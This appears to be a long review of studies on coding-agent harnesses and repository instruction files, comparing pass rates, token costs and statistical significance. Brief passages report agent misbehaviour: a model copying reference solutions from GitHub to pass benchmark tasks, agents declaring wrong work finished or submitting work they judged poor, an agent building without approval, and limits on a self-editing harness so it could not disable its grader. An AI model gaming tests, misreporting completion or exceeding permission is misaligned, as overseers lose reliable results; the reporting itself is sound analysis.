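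Later changes appear in Releasebot's *Jesse Vincent Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the project's release notes. In July Vincent shortened many of the skills and tested each cut. After he deleted a section arguing for writing tests first, agents told by a user to "just write it, tests after" followed the test-first rule in 5 of 10 runs, down from 8 of 10. A drop at least that large would happen by chance about one time in six even if the deletion had no effect, although the notes report corroboration on both Claude and Codex. Vincent put the arguments back in a shorter form. The test didn't measure whether following the rule produced better code.

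By September, Superpowers also asked for shorter plans. Its earlier instructions described the reader of a plan as an engineer with "zero context, questionable taste", and the plans spelled out the code in full. The new version describes a capable engineer who needs only the decisions, the interfaces and the tests. In a reproduction of the complaint that prompted the change, planning with the new instructions took a quarter of the time and about a third of the tokens. Agents running Sonnet 5 passed 9 of 9 checks with planted defects using the shorter plans, the same as with the longer ones. This is a fairly clear case of process that compensated for a model weakness and became unnecessary when the weakness went away.

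In another September change, Vincent expanded a skill instead of deleting it. The short skill for carrying out plans had performed the same as having no Superpowers at all, so he rebuilt it as a longer one with a log of completed tasks and a full review at the end. A layer that has no effect can be a bad version of a useful idea, so a failed test doesn't always mean a team should remove it.

Superpowers also asks for human approval less often. It used to stop every few tasks to check in with the user, and now it runs the whole plan. Since August, its coordinating agent has also settled most conflicts within a plan itself. That change followed a session that sat blocked for almost nine hours on a question the agent could have decided. The agent still stops before destructive or irreversible actions.

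At the start of a project, by contrast, Vincent added checks. An agent had taken a user's "that scope is ok" as permission to start building, so users now review the saved plan before anything runs. In the October version, the agent asks which technical choices the user wants to make, because an agent had designed an iOS app but then built a web app without asking about the platform. A stronger coding model would not prevent that mistake unless it also asked about the platform.

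### Rules turned into automated checks

OpenAI's account is more about adding process than removing it. *Harness engineering: leveraging Codex in an agent-first world* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how three engineers, later seven, spent five months building an internal product by prompting Codex, without writing any code by hand. The agents produced about a million lines of code and roughly 1,500 pull requests, which are sets of changes proposed for the main version of a project. This too is an anecdote, about a single project at the company that sells the agent.

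The team did remove the single large instruction file it had started with, which crowded out the task, went out of date quickly and was hard to check. It replaced that file with one of about 100 lines that pointed to separate documents on design, plans and security. This did not necessarily reduce the total documentation, since the agents were meant to find the rest when they needed it.

The developers turned rules that documents had failed to enforce into software checks. The product's code is divided into fixed layers, and code in each layer may depend only on certain other layers. Linters, which are programs that check code against fixed rules without running it, block any change that breaks these dependency rules. Their error messages explain how to fix the problem, so the instructions take up space in the agent's context window only when it breaks a rule. The checks leave other choices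 to the agent. For example, it must validate data that enters the system, but it can choose which library to use.

The team's reasons for these checks would still apply with a stronger model. An agent that broke a written rule in only 1% of pull requests would still produce about 15 violations in 1,500. Codex also copies patterns already in the repository, so one violation can lead to others. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code by hand, but later wrote down a set of principles and had agents regularly search for deviations. A better model would break fewer rules per change, but a team that used it to make many more changes could end up with as many violations as before.

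By contrast, human review of pull requests is optional, and few checks can block a merge. Lopopolo argues that agents produce changes much faster than people can read them, so correcting a mistake takes little effort, while waiting for review delays a lot of work. He adds that this approach would be irresponsible in a project with fewer changes. It would presumably also be irresponsible where a mistake is hard to undo, such as in a payment system, however quickly the agents work.

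Lopopolo doesn't compare the project with one that lacked the checks or kept human review. The team itself estimated that the product took a tenth of the usual time. He also warns against assuming that agents elsewhere could take a feature from prompt to merge without a similar investment in the repository. The team started with an empty repository and could design it for agents from the first day, which few teams with existing products can do. The team doesn't yet know whether the architecture will stay coherent over several years.

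## Simple and elaborate harnesses tested across models

When a developer changes the model and the harness together, it is hard to tell which change mattered. Researchers can separate the two effects by running one model in several harnesses on the same tasks, then repeating the comparison with a stronger model.

### Pipelines, loops and products

The harnesses in these experiments differ partly in who decides the next step. In Agentless, the programmers fixed the order in advance. The model locates the fault and then writes a patch, which the software checks. In mini-SWE-agent, the 100-line harness, the model chooses every step and has only a command line. OpenCode, a full product, also lets the model choose, but it adds separate tools for reading, searching and editing files and does more to manage the context.

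An older harness, SWE-agent, runs a free loop with special commands for viewing and editing files. Guo and colleagues credit it with the first experimental evidence that the design of these commands matters when the model stays the same.

In 2024, Agentless, a fixed pipeline, was well ahead of SWE-agent. *Agentless* (2024) reports that, with GPT-4o, the pipeline solved 38.8% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-agent solved 23.2%. The gap barely changed under the stricter tests in *UTBoost* (2025), where the scores were 38.4% and 22.4%, so weak tests do not explain it.

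The pipeline lost this lead as models improved. *Satori-SWE* (2025) lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 50.8% with Agentless and 53.0% with OpenHands, which lets the model choose its next step. SWE-agent still reached only 33.6% with the same model. With the next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even mini-SWE-agent solved 52.8%. Newer models were probably better at choosing their own steps. But separate teams produced these scores at different times, and none of them ran the newest models in the old pipeline.

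A newer model can still do badly in an unsuitable harness. On 50 SWE-bench tasks in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), GPT-5 solved 46% with SWE-agent and 12% with a generalist harness. The figures for GPT-4.1 were 44% and 2%. Those gaps are far too large to be chance. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used the leaderboard to estimate how much harnesses contribute, but say the data are too coarse to separate the effects of individual components.

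### Repairing issues

Hu and colleagues began with existing scores on SWE-bench Verified, where several harnesses had run the same Claude models. More elaborate harnesses beat mini-SWE-agent each time, but by less with the stronger model. Because a stronger model leaves fewer failures to fix, the last column of this table divides each gain by the share of tasks that mini-SWE-agent failed.

| Harness | Model | mini-SWE-agent's pass rate | Gain in points | Gain as a share of failures |
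|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 13.6 | 29% |
| OpenHands | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 5.5 | 16% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 9.6 | 20% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 4.1 | 12% |

Both harnesses fixed a smaller share of the failures with the stronger model, so they did help it less. The pattern is weaker for a third harness, which the leaderboard lists as "Tools". It fixed 22% of the failures with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 21% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 17% with Claude 4 Opus. These figures are also rough. The table implies 62.4% for SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while *Satori-SWE* reports 58.2% for the same pair.

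Hu and colleagues then ran their own experiment, testing five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on three benchmarks, for a total of 60 combinations. All ten models have openly available weights. They ran in non-thinking mode, so they were probably weaker than in ordinary use.

On 300 issue-repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode solved 18 more tasks than mini-SWE-agent (6 points) with Qwen3-Max, the weakest of the Qwen models, and 8 more (2.67 points) with Qwen3.7-Max, the strongest. A change of ten tasks could be chance, and Hu and colleagues give no confidence intervals. However, they report that the lead narrowed gradually as the models improved, and the Claude scores show the same trend.

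Across the DeepSeek series, the benefit of using OpenCode instead of mini-SWE-agent rose and then fell. It was small for the oldest model, DeepSeek-R1, and larger for models in the middle of the series, such as V3.1. With V4-Pro, the strongest, OpenCode solved 34.3% of tasks and mini-SWE-agent 33.7%, a difference of two tasks. Hu and colleagues suggest that a complex harness helps little when a model is too weak to use it or strong enough not to need it. Consistent with this, R1 made about 8 tool calls per task in OpenCode, half as many as in mini-SWE-agent.

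Whether OpenCode cost more than mini-SWE-agent depended on the model. Qwen3.7-Max used about twice as many prompt tokens in OpenCode, but V4-Pro used 37% fewer because it made more tool calls per step and needed about half as many steps. For V4-Pro, the elaborate harness was worth considering for its lower price, though it barely changed the pass rate.

### Building programs from scratch

The other two benchmarks gave almost the opposite result. In ProgramBench, the agent can run a finished program but has to write its own version from scratch, which may take tens of thousands of lines. In GitTaskBench, the agent has to plan and carry out a practical task with the help of an existing repository.

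On a sample of 70 ProgramBench tasks, only the newest models, such as Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better in OpenCode. On the 54 GitTaskBench tasks, models from Qwen3.6-Max and DeepSeek-V3.1 onward did better in it. Hu and colleagues then ran the two strongest models on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 51.7 and V4-Pro's from 45.1 to 52.5. On issue repair, it had raised V4-Pro's score by less than 1 point.

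Hu and colleagues offer two explanations. Issue repair follows a fairly standard sequence and usually changes a few functions, so a harness has less to organise. Developers may also have trained their models on tasks like those in SWE-bench, which have been prominent for years. If training is the cause, OpenCode's advantage on ProgramBench should shrink once developers train for that kind of work too, but the advantage may last if the cause is the work itself.

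The step limit may also have favoured OpenCode. To save money, Hu and colleagues allowed 300 steps per ProgramBench task instead of the usual 1,000, and an agent that makes several tool calls per step can do more within that limit. However, the average mini-SWE-agent run ended well below 300 steps, so the limit could matter only for the longest runs.

### Which parts of a harness helped

OpenCode has many parts, so its score doesn't reveal which of them were useful. Hu and colleagues therefore built NanoHarness, a version of mini-SWE-agent with five kinds of components that they could switch on separately. They tested each on the full ProgramBench set:

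| Added to mini-SWE-agent | Score, Qwen3.7-Max | Score, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Prompt tokens, Qwen / DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| File tools | +4.57 | +3.54 | +8% / +19% |
| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 | +7% / −10% |
| Planning | Small gain | Small gain | +21% / +4% |
| Skills | Smaller gain | Larger gain | +13% / +3% |
| General subagents | Loss | Loss | +10% / +52% |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 | −54% / −77% |
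| Everything | +7.37 | +6.21 | +16% / +7% |

The file tools let the model read part of a file, create a file, edit a passage, or find files by pattern. The model could already do all of this from the command line, so the gain came from a more convenient interface. Planning gave the model a to-do list of up to ten items, with reminders if it went several rounds without updating it. The six skills covered subjects such as diagnosing failed builds. Hu and colleagues suggest that the skills helped DeepSeek more because it was better at deciding when to open them.

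The two sets of subagents are the most relevant to human-written process. The general set divided the work as a software engineering textbook might, into requirements, architecture, coding, testing and repair. This set lowered both models' scores. The task-specific set had one subagent to study how the original program behaved, one to compare the new program with it, and one to review the result before submission. This set was the best single component for both models.

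People designed both sets of subagents, so both are human process. The useful set contained knowledge about this particular job, where the surest way to find errors is to compare two programs. The general set split the work into standard stages that strong models presumably already know, and the agents had to pass documents between them. A team with a different job would need different subagents, and the ones from ProgramBench might not help.

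Logs of the runs show how the successful parts changed the agents' behaviour. When asked to rebuild the program jq, Qwen3.7-Max in mini-SWE-agent tested the original 133 times and passed 25% of the hidden tests. In NanoHarness, it tested the original 43 times and passed 68%. On another program, calcurse, the bare agent tested the original only three times before it started writing. With NanoHarness, it tested the original 45 times first, and the score rose from 62% to 75%. These are selected examples, but Hu and colleagues found both too much and too little testing across the failed runs they read.

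Context compression cut prompt tokens by more than half but probably discarded requirements that the agent needed later. The full NanoHarness included compression and the general subagents, both of which hurt performance, and still came within about 2 points of OpenCode and Claude Code. It might have done better without them, but Hu and colleagues didn't test that combination.

### Tokens, idle turns and the "oversight tax"

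*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compares Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands, which are all fairly elaborate harnesses. Two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, attempted 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro once in each harness. The pass rates were 48%, 50% and 50% with Qwen, and 38%, 46% and 46% with MiniMax. Even the 8-point gap with MiniMax could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 18 points.

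The 40-fold gap in tokens per solved task, mentioned earlier, is between Goose, which used about 28,000 with Qwen, and OpenCode, which used 1.15 million. Much of that gap may come from how the harnesses count tokens. The figures for OpenCode and OpenHands include cached text, while Goose reports only a single total of its own. Goose solved 24 of 50 tasks and averaged 18 turns per task, so its figure works out to about 750 tokens per turn. That is implausibly low for a harness that has to resend the instructions and the conversation with each call. The paper says the ratio is robust because it rests on totals, but those totals may count different things. The gap between OpenCode and OpenHands, which use the same kind of total, is only 1.4-fold with Qwen and 1.8-fold with MiniMax.

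*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* also counts idle turns, in which the agent neither changed a file nor issued a new command. OpenCode averaged about two per task and Goose 0.2 to 0.3. The paper calls these turns an "oversight tax" because a person supervising the agent has to wait for them and read them to make sure nothing went wrong. The idea is useful because pass rates don't measure this burden. But the count is a weak measure of it, since nobody supervised these runs and a turn that the agent spends thinking also counts as idle. Idle turns made up less than a tenth of OpenCode's turns, so they can't explain much of the token gap.

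How the harnesses failed may matter more to a supervisor. By the paper's classification, OpenHands accepted a wrong solution as finished in 14 of its 100 runs, while Goose and OpenCode never did. When Goose failed, it was usually because it got stuck and stopped. OpenCode also failed this way many times, but it ran out of time more often than Goose. Two harnesses with the same pass rate can therefore need different amounts of checking afterwards.

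### Why the model's share looks small

In a larger test, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, then ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on the 642 tasks that remained. Pi, the only harness not described above, has structured file tools like OpenCode's.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
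| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Dan and colleagues calculate that the choice of harness explains 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7%, and the task 32%. Most of the rest is variation between runs that none of these explains. The percentages depend heavily on which models and harnesses the study included, so the low figures for both don't necessarily mean that neither matters much.

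The model's share is roughly the variance of the models' average pass rates divided by p(1 − p), where p is the overall pass rate. The three models averaged 96%, 97% and 89%, and the overall rate is 94%, so the share is 0.0015 / 0.057, or about 2.6%. Replacing Inkling with a model that solved 40% of the tasks would raise this to about 41%. The models' share is small because all three can do nearly all of the tasks. The harness's share is small too, because none of the three harnesses is as unsuitable as the generalist one was for GPT-5.

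When GLM-5.3 was moved from mini-SWE-agent to OpenCode, it solved 20 tasks it had previously failed and failed 15 it had previously solved. Kimi K3 gained 9 tasks and lost 8, and Inkling, the weakest model, gained 34 and lost 23. The break-even model requires counts of this kind, but each agent tried each task only once, so many of the changes are probably chance. None of the three differences is statistically significant.

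The only large differences were for Inkling, which scored 5.8 and 7.5 points lower in Pi than in the other two harnesses. The weakest model was therefore the most sensitive to its harness, as we would expect if models need less process as they improve. But Inkling did worse in Pi than in the much simpler mini-SWE-agent, so the extra structure didn't compensate for the model's weakness.

Token use varied less than in the Terminal-Bench Pro study. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three harnesses. Dan and colleagues also found that, for every model, running tests after the last edit was associated with roughly double the odds of success. The estimate adjusts for harness, programming language and run length, but an agent may also be more likely to reach a final test when its work is going well.

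Hu and colleagues used the original tasks, without these repairs. In 141 of the original tasks, the hidden tests required something that was missing from the instructions. V4-Pro failed two-thirds of its sample, and some of those failures may have been impossible for any harness to fix.

The study also shows why a restriction can be valuable even when it lowers the score. A frontier model with network access had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved only 237 of these after the researchers blocked GitHub. An elaborate harness with web tools could also gain points by copying solutions, so Dan and colleagues limited the agents' network access to the model.

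### Commercial harnesses on longer tasks

In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether commercial harnesses let agents complete longer tasks. It measures task length by how long a skilled person needs, and an agent's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds on half of the tasks. METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in its own ReAct harness, a plain loop of actions and results. It also ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, where several copies of the model propose and rate each action before the harness carries one out.

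Neither Claude Code nor Codex was clearly better than the harness METR compared it with. METR recalculated the result on many random resamples of its data to estimate the uncertainty. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Triframe may have been slightly ahead of Codex, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Only the ReAct test compares an elaborate harness with a simple one, because Triframe's loop is more complicated than Codex's. Codex and Claude Code do have much longer prompts, including instructions to keep a to-do list. In one run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. METR suspects that the model was reluctant to uncheck items it had already ticked off. This is only one anecdote, but it is a plausible example of human-written process making a result worse.

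METR's test is a little unfair to the products, because their developers built them for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to commit its changes, though there was no user to answer. METR also used GPT-5 instead of the version OpenAI trained for Codex, and it thinks extra prompting against giving up early would help. A larger token budget for Claude Code barely changed the result.

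### Harnesses written by models

Agents could still follow a written process if people stopped writing it, because a model can write it instead. The evolved harness of Lin and colleagues is one example. Barbaste and colleagues cite its component results, discussed earlier, as independent support for the claim that tools and memory matter more than prompts, but the original experiment supports a narrower conclusion.

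Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, started with a harness that had one tool, a command line. GPT-5.4 attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, a second agent analysed the logs, and a third edited the harness and recorded which tasks each edit should fix. The next round tested those predictions, and the system undid edits that failed. After ten rounds, the pass rate had risen from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for Codex. (Barbaste and colleagues give 71.9% as the evolved harness's score on SWE-bench Verified, but the original reports 75.6% there.)

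To find out where the gain came from, Lin and colleagues put each evolved part into the starting harness by itself:

- **Memory.** This held 12 lessons from earlier runs, on subjects such as how to package source code, and gave the largest gain.
- **Tools.** The plain command line had grown into a program of 1,364 lines that shows the agent hints from files near the ones it is using.
- **Middleware.** Software between the model and its tools forced one more check before the agent could finish.
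- **System prompt.** These 79 lines of general working discipline were the only part that lowered the score, by about two tasks.

A loss of two tasks could easily be chance. A model wrote the prompt, so the result isn't direct evidence about prompts written by people. The prompt also relied on the other evolved parts, which were missing when Lin and colleagues tested it alone. The memory was text too, so the gains seem to have come from specific knowledge, whether in text or in code, much as the task-specific subagents helped on ProgramBench. But the system learned its lessons on the tasks it was scored on, so the lessons' measured value may be inflated.

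The evolved parts also overlapped. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the complete harness gained only 7.3. On the 30 hardest tasks, memory alone scored 63.3%, while the complete harness scored 53.3%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to several parts requiring similar final checks, which used up the agent's time.

Results on new tasks and models are a better test. On SWE-bench Verified, the evolved harness solved 75.6% of tasks and the starting one 75.2%, a difference of two tasks in 500, but the evolved harness used 12% fewer tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2, the evolved harness raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 51.7% to 61.8%, Qwen 3.6 Plus from 56.2% to 62.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 36.5% to 41.6%. The weakest of the three models gained the least, which again suggests that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can use a complex harness.

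*AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain. Strong models built harnesses for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, which was then tested on questions about what people in a story believe or want. The best harness raised its average accuracy from 49% to 91%, mostly by moving work from the model into ordinary code that tracked who had seen what and enforced the answer format. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was stronger to begin with, gained less.

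These questions are far more uniform than software projects. In one of the four benchmarks, the builders found rules that could determine the answers. Such rules rarely exist for fixing a login bug in an unfamiliar repository, so the result is weak evidence of how much a model-written harness would help a coding agent.

Model-written harnesses also need some human control. The editing agent of Lin and colleagues could write only to the harness, so it could not disable the grader, switch to another model or increase its own reasoning. The agent predicted 51% of the tasks that its edits fixed but only 11% of those they broke. A team that lets an agent rewrite its process should therefore rerun the old tasks after each change rather than rely on the agent's explanation.

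### Which predictions hold

The prediction that a layer's benefit shrinks as models improve holds fairly well for issue repair. A team that mostly fixes well-described bugs with a strong model can probably use a simple harness without losing much, provided the harness suits the job. The prediction fails for building programs from scratch, where the strongest models gained the most from OpenCode.

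OpenCode barely helped V4-Pro on issue-repair tasks, even though the model failed two-thirds of them. The prediction that the same layer would help more on tasks the agent often fails therefore needs a similar correction. The kind of work seems to matter more than the failure rate. Long projects leave more room for a harness to organise exploration and checking, while a bug the agent fails to fix may require an insight that better tools can't supply.

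The best available comparison gives mixed evidence on cost. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 61.8% in the evolved harness, 8 points behind GPT-5.4 with only a command line, and Lin and colleagues don't compare the total cost per solved task. These benchmarks don't test the information prediction, because their tasks are meant to specify what the agent should build.

Most of the evidence in these comparisons concerns software, such as file tools and context management, or lessons that agents stored for themselves, rather than human-written rules. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* gave all three harnesses largely the same system prompt and the same four skills, so its results can't show whether that text was useful. A team could reasonably keep OpenCode's editing tools and delete the instruction file it wrote, or do the reverse. To find out whether the file helps, researchers have to change its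 text and keep the harness the same.

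## Trials of repository instruction files

By early 2026, more than 60,000 open-source repositories contained an instruction file, and agent developers were encouraging other teams to add one. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help agents complete tasks. The researchers, from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar, kept the agent, model and task the same and changed only the file.

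### With and without the file

The agents tested were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder, a small open-weight model. Each agent attempted the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite once with no instruction file and once with a file generated by its own set-up command.

The repositories in SWE-bench Lite have no instruction files written by their developers. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore built a second benchmark, CTXBENCH, with 138 tasks from 12 less popular Python repositories that do have them. On these tasks, each agent also worked with the developers' file as it stood just before the original change.

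Many of the original pull requests had vague descriptions and no tests. The researchers had a model write a precise task description and hidden tests for each one, based on the developers' change. They corrected the tests for 25 tasks by hand because those tests checked details the description did not specify, such as the exact wording of an error message.

| Agent on CTXBENCH | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
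|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Compared with having no file, generated files lowered the average pass rate by about 2 points on CTXBENCH and by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite. Developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences is statistically significant. The pass rate was 4.2 points higher with developers' files than with generated ones, a significant difference (p = 0.038).

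These results don't rule out a useful effect. A p-value of 0.038 for a gap of 4.2 points implies a standard error of about 2 points. If the comparison between developers' files and no file is about as precise, the true effect of developers' files could range from a loss of nearly 2 points to a gain of about 6.

Developer-written files helped the weakest model most, by 7.9 points, and the strongest model did slightly worse with them. We would expect this if the files made up for a model's lack of ability. But GPT-5.2 gained more than the weaker GPT-5.1 mini, and each pass rate in the table has a standard error of about 4 points, so the pattern could easily be chance.

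The effect on cost is clearer. Generated files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBENCH, and developers' files raised it by about 19%. These increases are statistically significant but small in dollar terms. Developers' files added about 9 cents per task, averaged over the four agents. If the gain of 2.4 points is real, each additional solved task cost less than $4, much less than having a developer repair the failure. If there is no gain, the team spends the 9 cents without improving the pass rate.

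The study became known for a stronger claim, made in the abstract of its February 2026 version, that context files, the researchers' term for instruction files, "tend to *reduce* task success rates". The Decoder covered the findings in *Context files for coding agents often don't help*, with a headline adding that the files "may even hurt performance". The abstract's general claim did not match the paper's own figures, which already showed a small gain from developers' files. The abstract of *Evaluating AGENTS.md* on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR claims only "no improvement", and the revised paper concludes that neither kind of file had a significant effect on success.

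### What the agents did with the files

The logs show that agents acted on the files, so the files' failure to help can't be explained by agents ignoring them. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They used repository-specific tools 2.5 times per task when the file mentioned them and fewer than 0.05 times otherwise.

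With an instruction file, the agents also ran more tests, searched more and read more files, which explains much of the added cost. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 mini, which reason more on harder tasks, used 2% to 22% more reasoning tokens. Gloaguen and colleagues take this as a sign that the additional instructions made the tasks harder.

Despite the extra exploration, neither kind of instruction file meaningfully reduced the number of steps an agent took before it first opened or edited a file that the developers had changed in their own fix. Many instruction files include an overview of the codebase, which is supposed to save the agent from searching. GPT-5.1 mini took significantly longer with an instruction file, because it ran commands to find the file and then read it, sometimes several times, although the harness had already put the text in its context.

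The researchers also removed one section at a time from the generated files and ran GPT-5.2 again. Without the section on testing, the cost fell by 21% on CTXBENCH and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, and the pass rate did not change significantly on either. A team could reasonably cut such a section if its agent already runs suitable tests. The additional tests may still have had a small benefit that a trial of this size could miss.

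Length seems to matter less than content. The developers' files ranged from 24 to 2,003 words, and the researchers found no clear relationship between length and either pass rate or cost. This does not support Anthropic's advice to keep files short, but it is only weak evidence against it, because the researchers compared files from different repositories and did not vary the length of the same file.

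An agent that follows its instruction file will also follow outdated instructions. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Xu and Wu found that Claude Code and Codex followed a stale file in about 90% of choices unless the researchers added a one-sentence fix. An outdated test command could therefore do more harm than no command.

### Files that supply missing information

Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that generated files mostly repeated documentation the agent could read anyway. To test this, they generated the files as before, then deleted the rest of the documentation and the example code from the CTXBENCH repositories. The generated files then improved performance by 2.7% on average and outperformed the developers' files. The gain is small, and the researchers left out Claude Code to save money, but the result fits the prediction that text helps more when it supplies information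 missing from the repository. It may also explain why some developers are sure their file helps, since many small projects have little other documentation.

Instruction files had little missing information to supply in this trial because CTXBENCH's task descriptions were already precise. When the researchers had SWE-bench Lite task descriptions rewritten in the same way, GPT-5.2's pass rate without an instruction file rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen3-30B-Coder's from 30.3% to 46.9%. These gains are much larger than any effect of an instruction file in the study. They may be somewhat inflated because the model that wrote the descriptions had seen the correct change, though the researchers told it not to reveal the solution. In ordinary work, where a request may be one vague sentence, an instruction file could supply some of the information these descriptions contained.

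*The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (Polandra, Higo and Kula, 2026) tested whether agents could rebuild five small Python libraries from an AGENTS.md file alone. It tried all 31 combinations of five kinds of content, including function descriptions, testing instructions and steps for rebuilding the library. Only 13% of the versions written by GPT-5.4 passed all the original tests, and none by the smaller Gemma 4 did. Including every kind of content did not reliably improve the result, and the most useful kind differed between the two models. Few teams would ask an agent to work this way, but the results suggest that adding sections is a poor substitute for knowing which information the agent needs.

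### A smaller trial with newer models

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5. The tasks came from three Python repositories: a package manager, a software kit for Google's Firebase service and a compiler called opshin. Codex attempted 17 tasks, and Claude Code attempted 15 of those. Each agent tried every task three times with no file, three times with the repository's full AGENTS.md file, and three times with a set of wiki pages it could open when needed. Khatri used hidden tests to score the 288 runs.

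| Condition | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 24 of 45 (53.3%) | 30 of 51 (58.8%) |
| Full AGENTS.md file | 25 of 45 (55.6%) | 29 of 51 (56.9%) |
| Wiki pages | 25 of 45 (55.6%) | 27 of 51 (52.9%) |

None of the differences is significant. For two of the repositories, the wiki was 10 to 18 times as long as the AGENTS.md file, so giving the agents more to read did not help either. Khatri estimates that any effect on the pass rate is smaller than 10 percentage points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex.

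A range that wide still includes effects that most teams would care about. If a file of a few hundred words raised Claude Code's pass rate from 53% to 60%, it would prevent about one failure in seven. In the harness comparisons described earlier, moving from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Sonnet raised mini-SWE-agent's pass rate by 12 points. Khatri's range for Codex doesn't rule out a gain or a loss that large.

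In Khatri's simulations, a trial with 17 tasks and three attempts at each would detect a true effect of 30 points only 57% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks. Since halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed, a 5-point effect might take 500 to 800. Khatri concludes that repeating the same tasks barely helps, but in his own figures, going from three attempts per task to ten raised the chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%.

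The choice of tasks also limited what the trial could detect. On most tasks, an agent either passed every time or failed every time, whatever it had to read. Small effects of a file can't be detected on such tasks, so the comparison depends on the few with mixed results. These were often different for the two agents, so tasks chosen to be moderately difficult for one agent may nearly all be too easy or too hard for another.

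Khatri also examined four failures in which the agent's code missed only a few hidden tests. He attributes them to poor implementation skill rather than missing knowledge of the repository. In one opshin task, for example, the agent built the requested optimisation but introduced a bug that no rule in an instruction file would obviously have prevented.

Two of his other examples are less clear. In a Firebase task, the code had to refresh a login token in advance, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri calls this a choice of architectural pattern. In another opshin task, he says the "exact behavioral specification" was missing. Both could be cases of missing information in the sense used earlier, since a sentence stating the intended behaviour might have been enough. But that sentence would belong in the task description or a spec, because a general instruction file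 can't list the intended behaviour of every future feature.

Khatri ran these last two tasks again with both agents. Codex failed all 18 attempts. Claude Code never passed the opshin task. It passed the Firebase task in two of three attempts with no file, one of three with the file and none of three with the wiki. Three attempts per condition are too few to show that the file or the wiki did harm, but there is no sign that either helped.

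### Studies that found a benefit

In January 2026, before either of these trials, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues reported in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* that agents finish sooner with an instruction file. They ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex on 124 pull requests from 10 repositories, with and without the developers' AGENTS.md file. The file cut the median running time from 99 seconds to 70 (29%). The median number of tokens the model wrote fell by 17%, but this had little effect on the total, which is nearly all input that the model reads. The median total rose by about 1%.

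These savings look like the opposite of what Gloaguen and colleagues found in the ETH study, and the type of agent doesn't explain the difference. One of the ETH study's four agents was Codex with GPT-5.2, a close relative of the model that Lulla and colleagues used. Developers' files raised this agent's average from 12.1 to 13.6 steps per task and its cost from $0.38 to $0.54. Khatri suggests that the type of agent might explain the difference, but he describes the ETH study as a test of Claude models, and three of its four agents were not Claude.

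But the two studies measured different things. Lulla and colleagues measured time and tokens but did not run tests to check whether the code was correct. They compared 50 results with the original pull requests by hand, but only to check that the agent had made a real attempt. An agent that skipped a useful test would finish sooner and look more efficient by these measures, so the study can't show whether the files made the agent more effective or just made it stop earlier.

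Lulla and colleagues' choice of files and tasks may also have made a benefit more likely. They used only files that covered coding conventions, the project's architecture and its purpose, and they limited the tasks to changes of at most 100 lines in at most five files. They suspect that such a file saves the agent from exploring the repository to learn how it is organised, which would be useful on a short task. However, they did not check this in their logs, and in the ETH logs agents explored more when they had a file.

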